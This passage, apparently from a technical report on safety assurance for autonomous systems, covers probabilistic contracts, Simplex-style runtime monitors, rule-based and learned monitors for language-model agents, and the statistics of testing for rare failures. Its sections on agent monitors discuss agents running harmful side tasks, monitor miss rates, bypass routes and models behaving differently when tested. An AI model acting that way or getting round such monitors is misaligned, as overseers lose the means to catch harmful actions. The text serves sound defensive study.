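When *p*₁ and *p*₂ come from tests, they are lower bounds calculated from the numbers of passes and failures, with confidence levels *c*₁ and *c*₂. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, both bounds are correct in the long run at least *c*₁ × *c*₂ of the time. Without independence, the reasoning used for the contracts gives at least *c*₁ + *c*₂ − 1.

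Evidence about two parts can be independent even when their failures are not. Fog might blind two sensors at once, but if engineers test each sensor in its own random sample of trips, the two bounds are still independent. If they calculate both bounds from the same test runs, the bounds may not be independent, because a batch of runs that happens to be easy can make both sensors look more reliable than they are.

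At high confidence levels, it makes very little difference whether a developer multiplies the levels, which assumes independence, or uses *c*₁ + *c*₂ − 1, which does not. Two bounds at 99.9% give 99.8001% by the first rule and 99.8% by the second. Ten bounds at 95% give about 60% and 50%, which are both too low to be much use. A developer with many bounds can instead fix the total allowed chance that any of them is wrong, then divide it among them. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) divides this total, α, equally among N estimates of how often a vision system makes each kind of mistake. With α at 5% and 100 estimates, each estimate is allowed only a 0.05% chance of being wrong.

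### ScenicProver's braking and drone studies

ScenicProver, which Vin and colleagues first posted in November 2025 and have since revised, does this bookkeeping automatically. A user describes the system's parts, their contracts and the range of situations the system might meet. The user then supports each contract in one of three ways. A formal proof in Lean gives a probability of 100%. Simulated tests give a lower bound on the probability at a chosen confidence level. The user can also assume a contract, with a stated probability and confidence, perhaps because a supplier vouches for it. ScenicProver combines the results and prints an assurance case that traces the figure for the whole system back to every proof, test and assumption.

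In the braking study, a car must stay more than a set distance behind the car ahead. It measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and a filter takes the middle of the three readings. The simulated radar sometimes reads too high when the car ahead is narrow, and the laser sometimes reads too low in rain or snow. Vin and colleagues assume that the radar is accurate if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and that the laser is accurate in certain weather. When both conditions hold, two of the three readings are within 0.1 of the true distance, so the middle reading is too, whatever the camera does. A Lean proof about the filter establishes this step.

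These conditions cover 35% of the situations in the study, so ScenicProver runs all its tests on the other 65%. Eight hours of simulation establish, at 99.9% confidence, that the perception system is accurate with probability at least 95.59%. Vin and colleagues assume that the brakes meet their contract with probability at least 99%, also at 99.9% confidence. The sum rule then gives a probability of at least 95.59 + 99 − 100 = 94.59% for the whole car, at 99.8% confidence.

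The second study simulates a drone flying along a wall in wind. The drone must never come within one metre of the wall or the floor, but must approach them when it is far away. It estimates its position from satellite signals and from a camera combined with motion sensors. The assumed contracts apply when satellite reception is good and the wind is below stated limits.

| | Emergency braking | Drone |
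|---|---|---|
| Situations covered without simulation | 35% | 53% |
| Lower bound using contracts | 94.59% | 99.81% |
| Lower bound for the baseline | 91.55% | 99.61% |
| Confidence level | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Simulation time for each bound | 8 hours | 8 hours |

The upper bound on the drone's failure rate fell from 0.39% to 0.19% because the analysis with contracts counted about twice as many successes as the baseline. The baseline tested the whole drone in 1,752 simulations without a failure. The analysis with contracts also had no failures in 1,738 simulations, and it counted another 1,980 situations as successes because the contracts covered them.

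The braking comparison is less convincing. Vin and colleagues say the baseline tested the system as a whole, but the printed assurance case shows that it tested only the perception system and used the same assumed 99% for the brakes. The test counts are also puzzling. Perception failed in 220 of 3,594 usable runs in the baseline (6.1%) and in 197 of 5,519 in the analysis with contracts (3.6%), including 1,876 situations that ScenicProver counted as passes without simulating them. Both percentages estimate how often perception fails across all situations, so they should be close. If 3.6% were right, the baseline should have had about 130 failures, and 220 is too many to be explained by chance.

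Among the runs that ScenicProver simulated in the analysis with contracts, the failure rate was 5.4%, much closer to the baseline. This is possibly because the simulated sensors also fail in the situations that ScenicProver skipped, even though the contracts rule out failures there. The cause may instead be harmless, such as a difference in how the two analyses chose their situations, and the counts alone can't show which explanation is right. But about 2.5 of the 3 percentage points of improvement come from this difference in failure rates. A reviewer could investigate by simulating a few hundred of the skipped situations.

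Even if the figures are right, they depend on untested assumptions. The sensor contracts stand in for manufacturers' specifications, and the 99% for the brakes stands in for tests that someone could run. If the true figure for the brakes were 97%, the bound for the car would fall to 92.59%. ScenicProver multiplies confidence levels, which requires independent evidence, but it also lets users take evidence for several contracts from the same runs. The tests cover only the simulated car, and Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

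A bound of 94.59% allows a failure in about one run in 18, which would be unacceptable in a real car. The two studies are deliberately simple demonstrations of the method.

### TaxiNet and replacing a vision network

TaxiNet is a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. From a camera image, it estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle of its heading. A controller uses those two estimates to steer, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes another picture. Boeing wanted to know whether the aircraft would stay within eight metres of the centre line and keep its heading within 35 degrees.

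To prove this directly, engineers would need a mathematical description of every image the camera could take. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced the camera and the network together with a table of how often the network makes each error. They divided the aircraft's position into five bands and its heading into three, and ran the network on 11,108 images for which they knew the right answers. The table for heading looks like this:

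| True heading | Images | Estimated as straight | Estimated as left | Estimated as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The resulting model is small enough to analyse exactly. At each step it draws an estimate at random from the row for the aircraft's true state, applies the controller's rule and moves the aircraft. The tool PRISM then adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that end with the aircraft off the taxiway or turned too far. For 30 steps this took less than a tenth of a second. The size of the network doesn't affect the analysis, because the table has the same number of rows however many parameters the network has.

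Păsăreanu and colleagues also tried a guard that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. It accepted 82.1% of the images. On those, the network put the heading in the right band 76% of the time, up from 70%, and the position 65.8% of the time, up from 62.4%. The calculated probability of leaving the taxiway fell as a result.

These are calculations about the model, and the percentages in the table come from a sample. When Păsăreanu and colleagues added confidence intervals to allow for this, the software couldn't get past four steps within two hours. They also left out errors that never occurred in the images, such as estimating a left heading as right, although zero cases in 2,101 doesn't make an error impossible. (In the one case where they could compare, including such errors made little difference.)

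In a second study, *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) used no error rates. They let the network's estimates be arbitrarily wrong and calculated which sequences of estimates would still keep the aircraft safe. The result is the *weakest assumption*, the least demanding contract for the camera and network that is enough for safety. If *M*₁ is the controller and aircraft, *M*₂ the camera and network, *A* the assumption and *P* the safety property, the argument is:

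1. If *M*₁ operates in a system that satisfies *A*, then *P* holds.
2. *M*₂ satisfies *A*.
3. Therefore *P* holds for *M*₁ and *M*₂ together.

The contract allows some wrong estimates. In a version with three position bands and three heading bands, there are nine possible estimates. If the aircraft is well to the right of the centre line and pointing further right, three of the nine are safe because they make the controller turn left, though two of those three are wrong about the position or the heading. In the most detailed version, with 303 possible estimates, the contract is a state machine with 301 states. An ordinary laptop computed it in about 82 seconds from a 92,709-state model of the controller and aircraft.

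Păsăreanu and colleagues proved step 1 for simplified models of the controller and the aircraft. They consider step 2 infeasible to prove, and propose checking the network's estimates during operation and stopping the aircraft if a sequence breaks the contract. When they checked the combined model, it was safe. However, the probability that the network breaks the contract approached 1 as journeys got longer, even for the more accurate of two versions of the network. In the model, an aircraft with this monitor would be safe but would eventually stop on the taxiway.

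Other researchers replace the camera but keep the network. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a learned model of the camera's images and compares its output with images not used in training. It applies this method to taxiing and emergency braking, and describes braking as the benchmark that "remains open".

### How a correct composition can still mislead

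Both TaxiNet studies started from one set of images or one simplified model, and the first assumes that its images come from the conditions the aircraft will meet. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) found that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. A table built from an equal mixture would give about 73%, which is too low for bright conditions and dangerously high for dark ones. Watson and colleagues build a separate table for each condition and calculate a bound that holds whatever order the conditions occur in. Someone still has to list the conditions, and the bound doesn't cover any that are left out.

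In the slides for *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Pasareanu answers the worry about unrepresentative images by saying that the system should be safe at least in the average case. That is a reasonable minimum, and a safety case could use the result to support that claim, but not a claim about all weather.

Shared causes of failure are dangerous when a design relies on backup parts. Suppose a car has two sensors, each of which fails on 1% of trips, and needs only one of them to work. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail on one trip in 10,000. If fog causes every failure and disables both sensors at once, both fail on one trip in 100. The rule *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1 holds even when failures share a cause because it doesn't assume independence, but a developer who multiplies failure probabilities has to justify that assumption.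 The TaxiNet table has a similar problem because its model draws a new error at every step, whereas low sun on a real taxiway could cause the same error in dozens of consecutive images.

Interactions that nobody wrote into a contract are harder to find. Hard braking tips a car's nose down, which can point its radar at the road. If the supplier tested the radar on a level car, the radar's contract may fail during hard braking. None of the three contracts in the braking example mentions the car's tilt, so checking the logic won't reveal the problem. Engineers are more likely to find it by testing the assembled car, so it's worth doing some whole-system testing even when the contracts appear to make it unnecessary.

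With language models, the first difficulty is writing the contract. Zhao's case study is a system that looks up documents before a language model writes an answer. Its software treats the system as "truthful" only if the documents have a certificate of accuracy and the search finds the relevant ones often enough, in the example more than 90% of the time. Meeting both requirements doesn't guarantee a truthful answer, because a language model can misread an accurate document or add a false sentence of its own. A guarantee would also need a contract of the form "given the right documents, the answer is true", and nobody can currently state all the conditions under which that holds. Even a change in the wording of a question may break it. Pasareanu's slides list "Assumptions for LLMs?" as future work.

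A more promising approach is to design the other parts so that their guarantees don't depend on what the language model outputs. For the medicines chatbot, engineers can allow the model to output any text, as Păsăreanu and colleagues allow the network's estimates to be arbitrarily wrong, and still prove that no prescription goes out without a doctor's approval. This works for claims about what the system can do to the outside world, but not for claims about the quality of the advice.

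### What to recheck when one part changes

Suppose a supplier replaces the radar in the braking system. If the new radar satisfies the old contract, the proofs about the controller and the filter remain valid, and engineers need new evidence only about the radar. If the new radar is accurate only for vehicles at least two metres wide, they also have to recheck every argument that used the old limit. A smaller share of situations will then be covered without testing, so the tests will have to cover more.

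This saving applies only to evidence about separate parts. In the drone study, Vin and colleagues proved the controller's contract on its own, but they simulated the whole drone for the 47% of situations outside the rated conditions. A new controller would require a new proof and new simulations, because the old controller flew the drone in all the existing ones. A safety case should therefore record which parts were present when engineers collected each piece of evidence.

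For TaxiNet, a new network or camera requires a new table of error rates but doesn't change the weakest assumption, because neither is used to calculate it. A new controller requires recalculating the weakest assumption, but the table remains valid as long as the images for each position and heading look the same, which they wouldn't if sharper turns blurred them. The guard's 82.1% acceptance rate is more easily invalidated, because it is an average over all positions and a new controller may steer the aircraft into the difficult ones more often.

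Developers also need to know when a part has changed. Zhao's framework attaches each result to a cryptographic hash of the file it describes, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It also records the test conditions, such as the dataset and software version. A retrained model has a new fingerprint, so the old model's results aren't attached to it. A company that uses another firm's language model over the internet usually can't compute this fingerprint. It needs the provider to agree to keep a fixed version available and announce changes. Otherwise, its evidence may describe a model it no longer uses.

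## When can a runtime monitor carry the safety claim?

A runtime monitor lets a developer claim that a system is safe without verifying its most complicated part. For example, the developer doesn't have to prove that a neural network always drives well if a backup takes over whenever it drives badly. The claim then depends on the monitor, the backup, and the switch from the network to the backup, which may all be simple enough to verify.

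### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. An advanced controller, such as a neural network, runs the system most of the time. A baseline controller performs less well but is simple enough to verify. A decision module checks what the advanced controller is about to do, and gives control to the baseline controller if the system would otherwise become unsafe. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this design to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. Engineers have used Simplex in pacemakers, avionics and a fleet of remote-controlled cars, according to *S3A* (2012).

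The decision module has to switch to the baseline controller before the system becomes unsafe. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, five metres behind a parked van, hasn't hit anything yet but can't brake in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore distinguishes two sets of states. A state is *admissible* if it satisfies every safety constraint at that moment. The *recoverable* states are a smaller set, *R*, chosen so that if the baseline controller takes over anywhere in *R*, the system stays in *R* from then on, which means the module has to switch while the system is still in *R*.

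The decision module checks only at intervals, so engineers commonly shrink *R* by a margin based on how fast the state can change and how long the interval is. In the earlier braking example, the margin would be at least two metres, the distance the car can travel between checks.

Working out *R* is the difficult part. Engineers can calculate switching conditions in advance to save computing time during operation, but these conditions can be overcautious, according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026). They can also derive the conditions one component at a time, using contracts about each component's surroundings, as *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) does.

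Another option is to check during operation whether recovery is still possible. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) shows that such checks can replace a proof in advance that the baseline controller is safe. In one case study, the checks provably prevent collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the neural networks controlling the aircraft sometimes output unsafe commands. A safety case for this design has to justify the runtime checker and its model of the aircraft instead of the baseline controller.

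### Shields and operating-condition monitors

A shield checks each action the system proposes and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones. Unlike Simplex, which hands over control, a shield can change a single action and leave the advanced controller in charge. If TaxiNet's controller commanded a right turn at the right-hand edge of the taxiway, a shield could substitute a left turn. Pasareanu points out that a monitor on the network's position estimates can catch an error earlier than a shield, which checks only the resulting steering command.

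An operating-condition monitor checks whether the system is still within the conditions for which engineers verified it. The braking guarantee in the previous section assumed a dry road, so a car that relies on it could carry a sensor that detects water on the road. An alarm from that sensor means that the evidence for the guarantee no longer applies, so the car has to slow down or hand over to a driver, even if no crash is coming.

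The TaxiNet guard that rejects unreliable images does a similar job. Software looks for patterns of network activity that accompanied wrong estimates in the training data and turns them into rules. If enough images match the rules, the aircraft can hand control to the pilot. Because the rules come from examples, a safety case needs test results showing how well they work.

### Acting in time

Suppose a car comes round a bend at 20 metres per second and a van is parked 40 metres ahead. The neural network driving the car doesn't brake. Without intervention, the car hits the van after two seconds.

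The fallback is full braking. As in the earlier braking example, the car loses 8 metres per second every second and needs 25 metres to stop. Braking has to start within the first 15 metres, which the car covers in 0.75 seconds. The monitor and the switch have to share that time. With speed *v*, deceleration *a*, detection delay *t*₁, switching delay *t*₂ and distance *d*, the condition is:

*v*(*t*₁ + *t*₂) + *v*² / 2*a* < *d*

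If detection takes 0.3 seconds and switching takes 0.2, the car travels 10 metres before it brakes and stops 5 metres short of the van. If detection takes 0.6 seconds, perhaps because the monitor waits for several matching readings, the car travels 16 metres before it brakes and hits the van at 4 metres per second. The monitor still raised the alarm 1.4 seconds before the car would have hit the van without braking, so a test that counted every alarm before impact as a success would count this one.

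The delays in the formula have to be worst cases, because delays that average 0.3 seconds can occasionally reach 0.6. The fallback's assumptions matter just as much. On a wet road where the car slows by only 5 metres per second each second, it needs 40 metres to stop, and even an instant switch leaves no room. The car would have to take the bend more slowly, at about 17 metres per second. For similar reasons, the braking controller that Vin and colleagues describe uses a danger threshold that depends on speed.

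### Observing the hazard and falling back safely

Speed is easy to monitor because a simple sensor can measure it, but pedestrians are much harder to monitor. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, want simple, conventionally engineered guards to monitor AI components, so that the safety case needs only weak assumptions about the AI. They concede that a guard for a self-driving car has to perceive other road users, which is difficult without machine learning. A guard that uses machine learning has the same weakness as the system it monitors. They therefore propose layers of guards, in which a simpler or different guard monitors any guard with AI perception, and the last layer contains no AI.

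A monitor also needs a definition of the hazard, which the medicines chatbot's developer has for unapproved prescriptions but not for harmful advice.

The fallback must be safe from every state in which the monitor might invoke it, and false alarms make that set large. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, which uses a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre to keep fighter aircraft from hitting the ground. A false alarm could trigger this fallback near another aircraft. Stopping is a good fallback for an aircraft on an empty taxiway but not for a car on a motorway. Handing over to a person is safe only if that person is paying attention and has time to act.

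The developer also has to show that nothing can bypass the monitor. One design in *S3A* puts the decision module and the safety controller on a separate chip, so that malicious software in the main controller can't switch them off. For a software agent, the safety case should list every way the agent can affect the outside world and show that the monitor covers each one. It should also state what happens if the monitor crashes or lacks the data it needs.

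A monitor can also stop working because people disable alarms that waste their time. The TaxiNet guard rejected about 18% of images. If three rejections in a row handed control to the pilot, and rejections were independent, this would happen on about one 30-step journey in eight. Rejections probably aren't independent, since poor light can spoil many images in succession. Requiring more rejections in a row would reduce false alarms but delay real ones, so the developer has to take the timing calculation into account when choosing the number. The safety case needs a measured rate of false alarms, a reason to think that operators will accept that rate, and a rule about who may turn the monitor off.

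### Enforcing rules on language-model agents

A language-model agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, such as an instruction to cancel a booking. Tool calls are a convenient place for a monitor because software can check each one against explicit rules before it runs.

In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) write each rule as a trigger, a check and an enforcement step. In their example, a bank transfer triggers a check on whether the recipient is outside the family, and if so, the system asks the user for confirmation. They tested such rules on agents that write code, control a household robot and drive a car. With the rules, the share of hazardous tasks the robot carried out fell from as much as 79% in one category to zero in all ten, and the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%.

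Wang and colleagues wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in the test sets. The zeros therefore show that the monitor enforces its rules, but they provide little evidence about hazards that the rule writers haven't read about. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught 87.26% of risky code and 70.96% of the robot's risky tasks, and prevented law-breaking in five of eight driving scenarios, compared with all eight for the handwritten rules.

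Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, went further and proved in Lean that their monitor allows a tool call only when the formal rules permit it. The monitor also refuses any call for which it lacks the necessary data. The rules are for customer-service agents, and one requires the customer to have confirmed the exact change the agent is about to make. They ran five small and medium-sized models on 278 simulated tasks each. Without the monitor, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something, in 28 of the 1,390 runs. With the monitor, they made none. Task success was 72.7% without the monitor and 70.9% with it when its refusals included explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

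A monitor's rules can block legitimate tasks along with attacks. In a test on simulated attacks, Sankar and colleagues let the agents read records but not change them. The monitor cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the agents' success rate on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of those tasks required changes. In telecoms, where harmless tasks rarely require changes, the success rate of attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4% and harmless tasks were unaffected. The monitor checks only tool calls, so it can't guarantee that the agents' replies are free of harmful text.

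Blocking a call isn't always a safe fallback. If a monitor lets an agent cancel a customer's flight but then blocks it from booking the replacement, the customer is left worse off. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, 2026) found that monitoring could stop up to 94% of forbidden actions by two models, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely. After a block, they recovered at most 21% of the time.

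*Soteria* (He, Desai et al., 2026) tries to prevent such dead ends by having the agent write a plan first. A verifier checks the plan against the rules, a monitor checks each call as it happens, and after a block the agent consults the plan for a permitted alternative. On 207 tasks with four models, no run broke a rule, while the best rival method broke rules in 7% of tasks on the benchmark where it did best. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 90.4% of the retail tasks without a violation, compared with 46.5% for the best alternative. That gain is more informative than the absence of violations, because the monitor enforces the same rules used to count violations. He and colleagues also corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results.

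None of these proofs shows that the formal rules match the meaning of the company's written policy. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and cites one benchmark on which language models correctly translated only 24.8% to 34.2% of descriptions into a formal planning language. Sankar's and He's teams both used language models to draft rules and then corrected them by hand, which is sensible but depends on the people doing the correcting. Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but note that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. They rated seven of the field's nine main claims at their lowest level of certainty.

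A reviewer should also ask which software a proof covers. *Agenra* (2026), which describes another verified monitor for agents, states that some of its proofs cover the deployed code and others cover companion models. The proofs do not cover its descriptions of what each tool does or any hidden effects of the tools.

### Rule-based and learned monitors

Many developers instead use a learned monitor, often a second language model that checks whether each proposed action is safe. It can assess intentions and meaning, which are hard to put into rules. It can also read the agent's written reasoning, although that reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model will do. Nobody can currently prove that such a monitor catches every unsafe action, so the developer needs statistical evidence about its mistakes.

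*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of monitor on recorded runs of coding agents, some with a harmful side task and some without. Its rule-based monitor, also called Tether, runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records which files and network addresses the command uses, and keeps the changes only if the rules permit them. The monitor also tracks where sensitive data has gone, so it can allow an agent to upload a report but later block the same command because the agent has since copied confidential data into the report.

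The learned monitor was Auto Mode, part of Anthropic's Claude Code. Sistla and colleagues tested it with its default instructions and again with Tether's rules written into them.

| Benchmark | Monitor | Harmful runs missed | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 0 of 199 | 2.3% |
| | Auto Mode, default | 26 of 199 (13.1%) | 35.3% |
| | Auto Mode with Tether's rules | 35 of 199 (17.6%) | 14.7% |
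| LinuxArena | Tether | 0 of 145 | 5.0% |
| | Auto Mode, default | 3 of 145 (2.1%) | 5.7% |
| | Auto Mode with Tether's rules | 2 of 145 (1.4%) | 1.7% |

The comparison favours Tether, because Sistla and colleagues included only runs in which Tether could trace and model every action. They estimate that 28.2% of runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other require a judgement about content that no formal monitor can make. A developer could reasonably use rules for what can be defined in software and a learned monitor for the rest.

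Tether's false alarms would still burden operators. Across both benchmarks, it flagged 4.7% of harmless runs. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, operators would see about 47 false alarms for each real one. Sistla and colleagues reply that most of the flagged runs contained unrequested edits to protected files, so an operator might want to know about many of them.

### How often harm gets past the monitor

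The basic calculation for a monitored system is:

P(harm) = P(unsafe action) × P(monitor misses it | unsafe action)

The vertical bar means "given that". The formula assumes that every missed action causes harm and that the fallback prevents harm whenever the monitor raises an alarm. If the fallback can fail or start too late, the developer has to add the probability of harm after a successful detection.

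Suppose an agent does something unsafe in one run in 1,000. If the default version of Auto Mode monitored it with the same miss rate as on LinuxArena, harm would occur in about one run in 48,000. With its miss rate on MonitoringBenchHonest, harm would occur in about one run in 7,700. Both calculations use the same monitor but different unsafe actions. A developer who measured the miss rate on one benchmark and deployed the agent on work like the other could therefore misestimate the risk of harm by a factor of six.

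The error can be larger when the system and its monitor fail for the same reason, like the two sensors in fog. Suppose a driving network misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and a camera-based monitor misses one in 100. If both have trouble with people in dark clothes at night, the monitor might miss half of the pedestrians that the network misses. Together they would then miss one pedestrian in 20,000, which is 50 times the one in a million you would get by multiplying the two rates. The monitor's 1% miss rate is correct for pedestrians in general, but the correct rate to use in the formula is its miss rate for pedestrians the network has missed.

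To measure the monitor's miss rate directly, the developer needs a sample of the system's own unsafe actions, but a mostly safe system produces very few. Developers usually have to provoke unsafe actions or invent them, and then argue that the real ones would be no harder to detect. A verified rule-based monitor reduces the problem because, if its assumptions hold, it misses no action that its rules forbid. The developer still has to estimate how many harmful actions the rules allow.

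## How much can testing show about rare failures?

Miss rates for monitors, like the failure rates of the simulated car and drone, come from samples of tests. A sample with few or no failures can support a claim about how often a system fails. However, the number of tests needed grows quickly as failures get rarer, and the claim holds only under conditions that are easy to violate.

### The bound from a clean record

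Suppose a system fails each test with probability *p*, and the tests are independent. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a long clean record would be a remarkable piece of luck. To get a bound at confidence level *c*, the developer finds the value of *p* at which that luck would have a probability of exactly 1 − *c*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − *c*, so *p* = 1 − (1 − *c*)^(1/*n*)

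A system with a failure probability above *p* would produce a clean record over *n* tests less than 1 − *c* of the time. A developer who always claims "the failure probability is at most *p*" after a clean record will therefore be right in at least a fraction *c* of cases. At 95% confidence, *p* is close to 3/*n*.

For the 1,752 failure-free baseline simulations in the drone study, the formula gives the 0.39% bound that ScenicProver reported at 99.9% confidence.

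If some tests fail, the exact method is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which Vin and colleagues also use. With *k* failures, it is the value of *p* at which *k* or fewer failures would have a probability of 1 − *c*. For one failure, the equation is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 1 − *c*

If a system passes all 299 of its tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is just under 1%. If it fails one of them, the bound rises to 1.58%, although the observed failure rate is only 0.33%. The developer then needs a test of 473 runs with only one failure to bring the bound back to 1%.

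| Failure probability to rule out, at 95% confidence | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| More than 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| More than 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

The last row is roughly the limit that Rushby considers feasible. At one test a minute, 30,000 tests take three weeks.

### Failures once in a billion hours

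Some safety requirements are far stricter. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement for civil airliners of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even this requirement allows about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

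In the same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* examined the obvious ways to shorten testing and found none sufficient. If the target is one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, a system that just meets it would take an average of 114 years to produce its first failure, even with 10,000 copies running at once.

Testing faster than real time helps with systems that rarely have to act. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to about 1.3 years. But a flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so faster testing saves little time. Somebody also has to decide whether each output was correct, which can take longer than producing it.

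Another idea is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. Each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. In their data from a command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

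Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied similar reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. American road traffic caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that its self-driving cars have no higher a fatality rate, a developer would need about 275 million miles without a fatality. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. If one fatality occurred, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles. The developer would presumably also want to update the software during that time.

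According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its top integrity level, yet recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. These calculations show that testing alone can't support the claim that an airliner or self-driving car is safe, so a developer who makes that claim needs other evidence. They don't show that either is unsafe.

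### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference can account for that other evidence. The developer chooses a *prior*, a probability distribution for the failure rate based on what is known before testing, and updates it with the test results. However, few people can defend a complete distribution, and its exact shape can greatly affect the result.

In 2011, Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Bev Littlewood and colleagues described a more cautious version, now known as conservative Bayesian inference. The developer only has to defend a limited statement, such as "we are 90% sure that the failure probability is at most one in 10,000". The calculation then uses the least favourable distribution that fits the statement.

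Let θ be the prior probability that *p* is at most ε, and let *b* be the larger value that the developer wants to claim as a bound. In the least favourable case, *p* is exactly ε with probability θ, and otherwise just above *b*. After *n* tests without failure, the probability that *p* is at most *b* is at least:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)ⁿ]

Suppose the developer wants to be 95% sure that the failure probability is at most one in 1,000, and ε is one in 10,000.

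| Prior probability that *p* ≤ 1 in 10,000 | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

A good prior can replace most of the 2,995 tests in the earlier calculation. A weak one replaces none, because the method assumes the worst about everything the prior leaves open. (The 95% here is a degree of belief about the system, not a confidence level.)

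The last row should worry a reviewer, because a sufficiently confident developer doesn't have to test at all. Overconfidence also inflates the result in less extreme cases. If a developer claims a prior of 90% and runs 830 tests, but the evidence justifies a prior of only 50%, the final confidence should be 68% instead of 95%.

The prior therefore has to rest on evidence about this particular system, such as proofs about its parts or the operating record of a very similar product. The developer should set the prior before testing and mustn't base it on the tests that will later update it, because that would count those tests twice. Evidence of a careful development process is weaker support, given Rushby's objection that nobody has justified turning such evidence into a probability.

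For conventional software, a proof or a very simple design can support some belief that the program has no faults. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that anyone could claim this of a machine-learning model for a real-world task. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) also find it hard to gather the prior knowledge that these methods need. They acknowledge that one of their earlier papers supplied the Bayesian mechanism but didn't discuss where that knowledge would come from.

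### Conditions on the tests

All of these formulas assume that the tests are a random sample from the operational profile, the mix of situations the system will meet in use. Suppose the medicines chatbot gives a harmful answer to one in 1,000 ordinary questions and to one in ten questions about combining several drugs. If questions about combinations make up 1% of the test questions but 10% of patients' questions, the chatbot will fail about 0.2% of the tests but about 1.1% of the time in use. Running more tests with the same mix would not reveal the difference.

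Littlewood and Strigini warn that nobody knows how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. Machine learning adds to the difficulty because, as Dong and colleagues observe, developers often balance their datasets so that the model learns rare categories as well as common ones. A balanced dataset doesn't match the operational profile. Records of real use can supply the right proportions without being labelled. Even a perfectly representative sample of questions can give misleading results if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently.

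Tests aren't independent when they are near-copies of each other. Suppose a developer writes 13 questions and has a language model reword each one 23 times, giving 299 tests. If all the versions of a question pass or fail together, the 299 tests provide only as much evidence as 13 independent ones. If none fail, the upper bound on the failure rate is then 21% instead of 1%.

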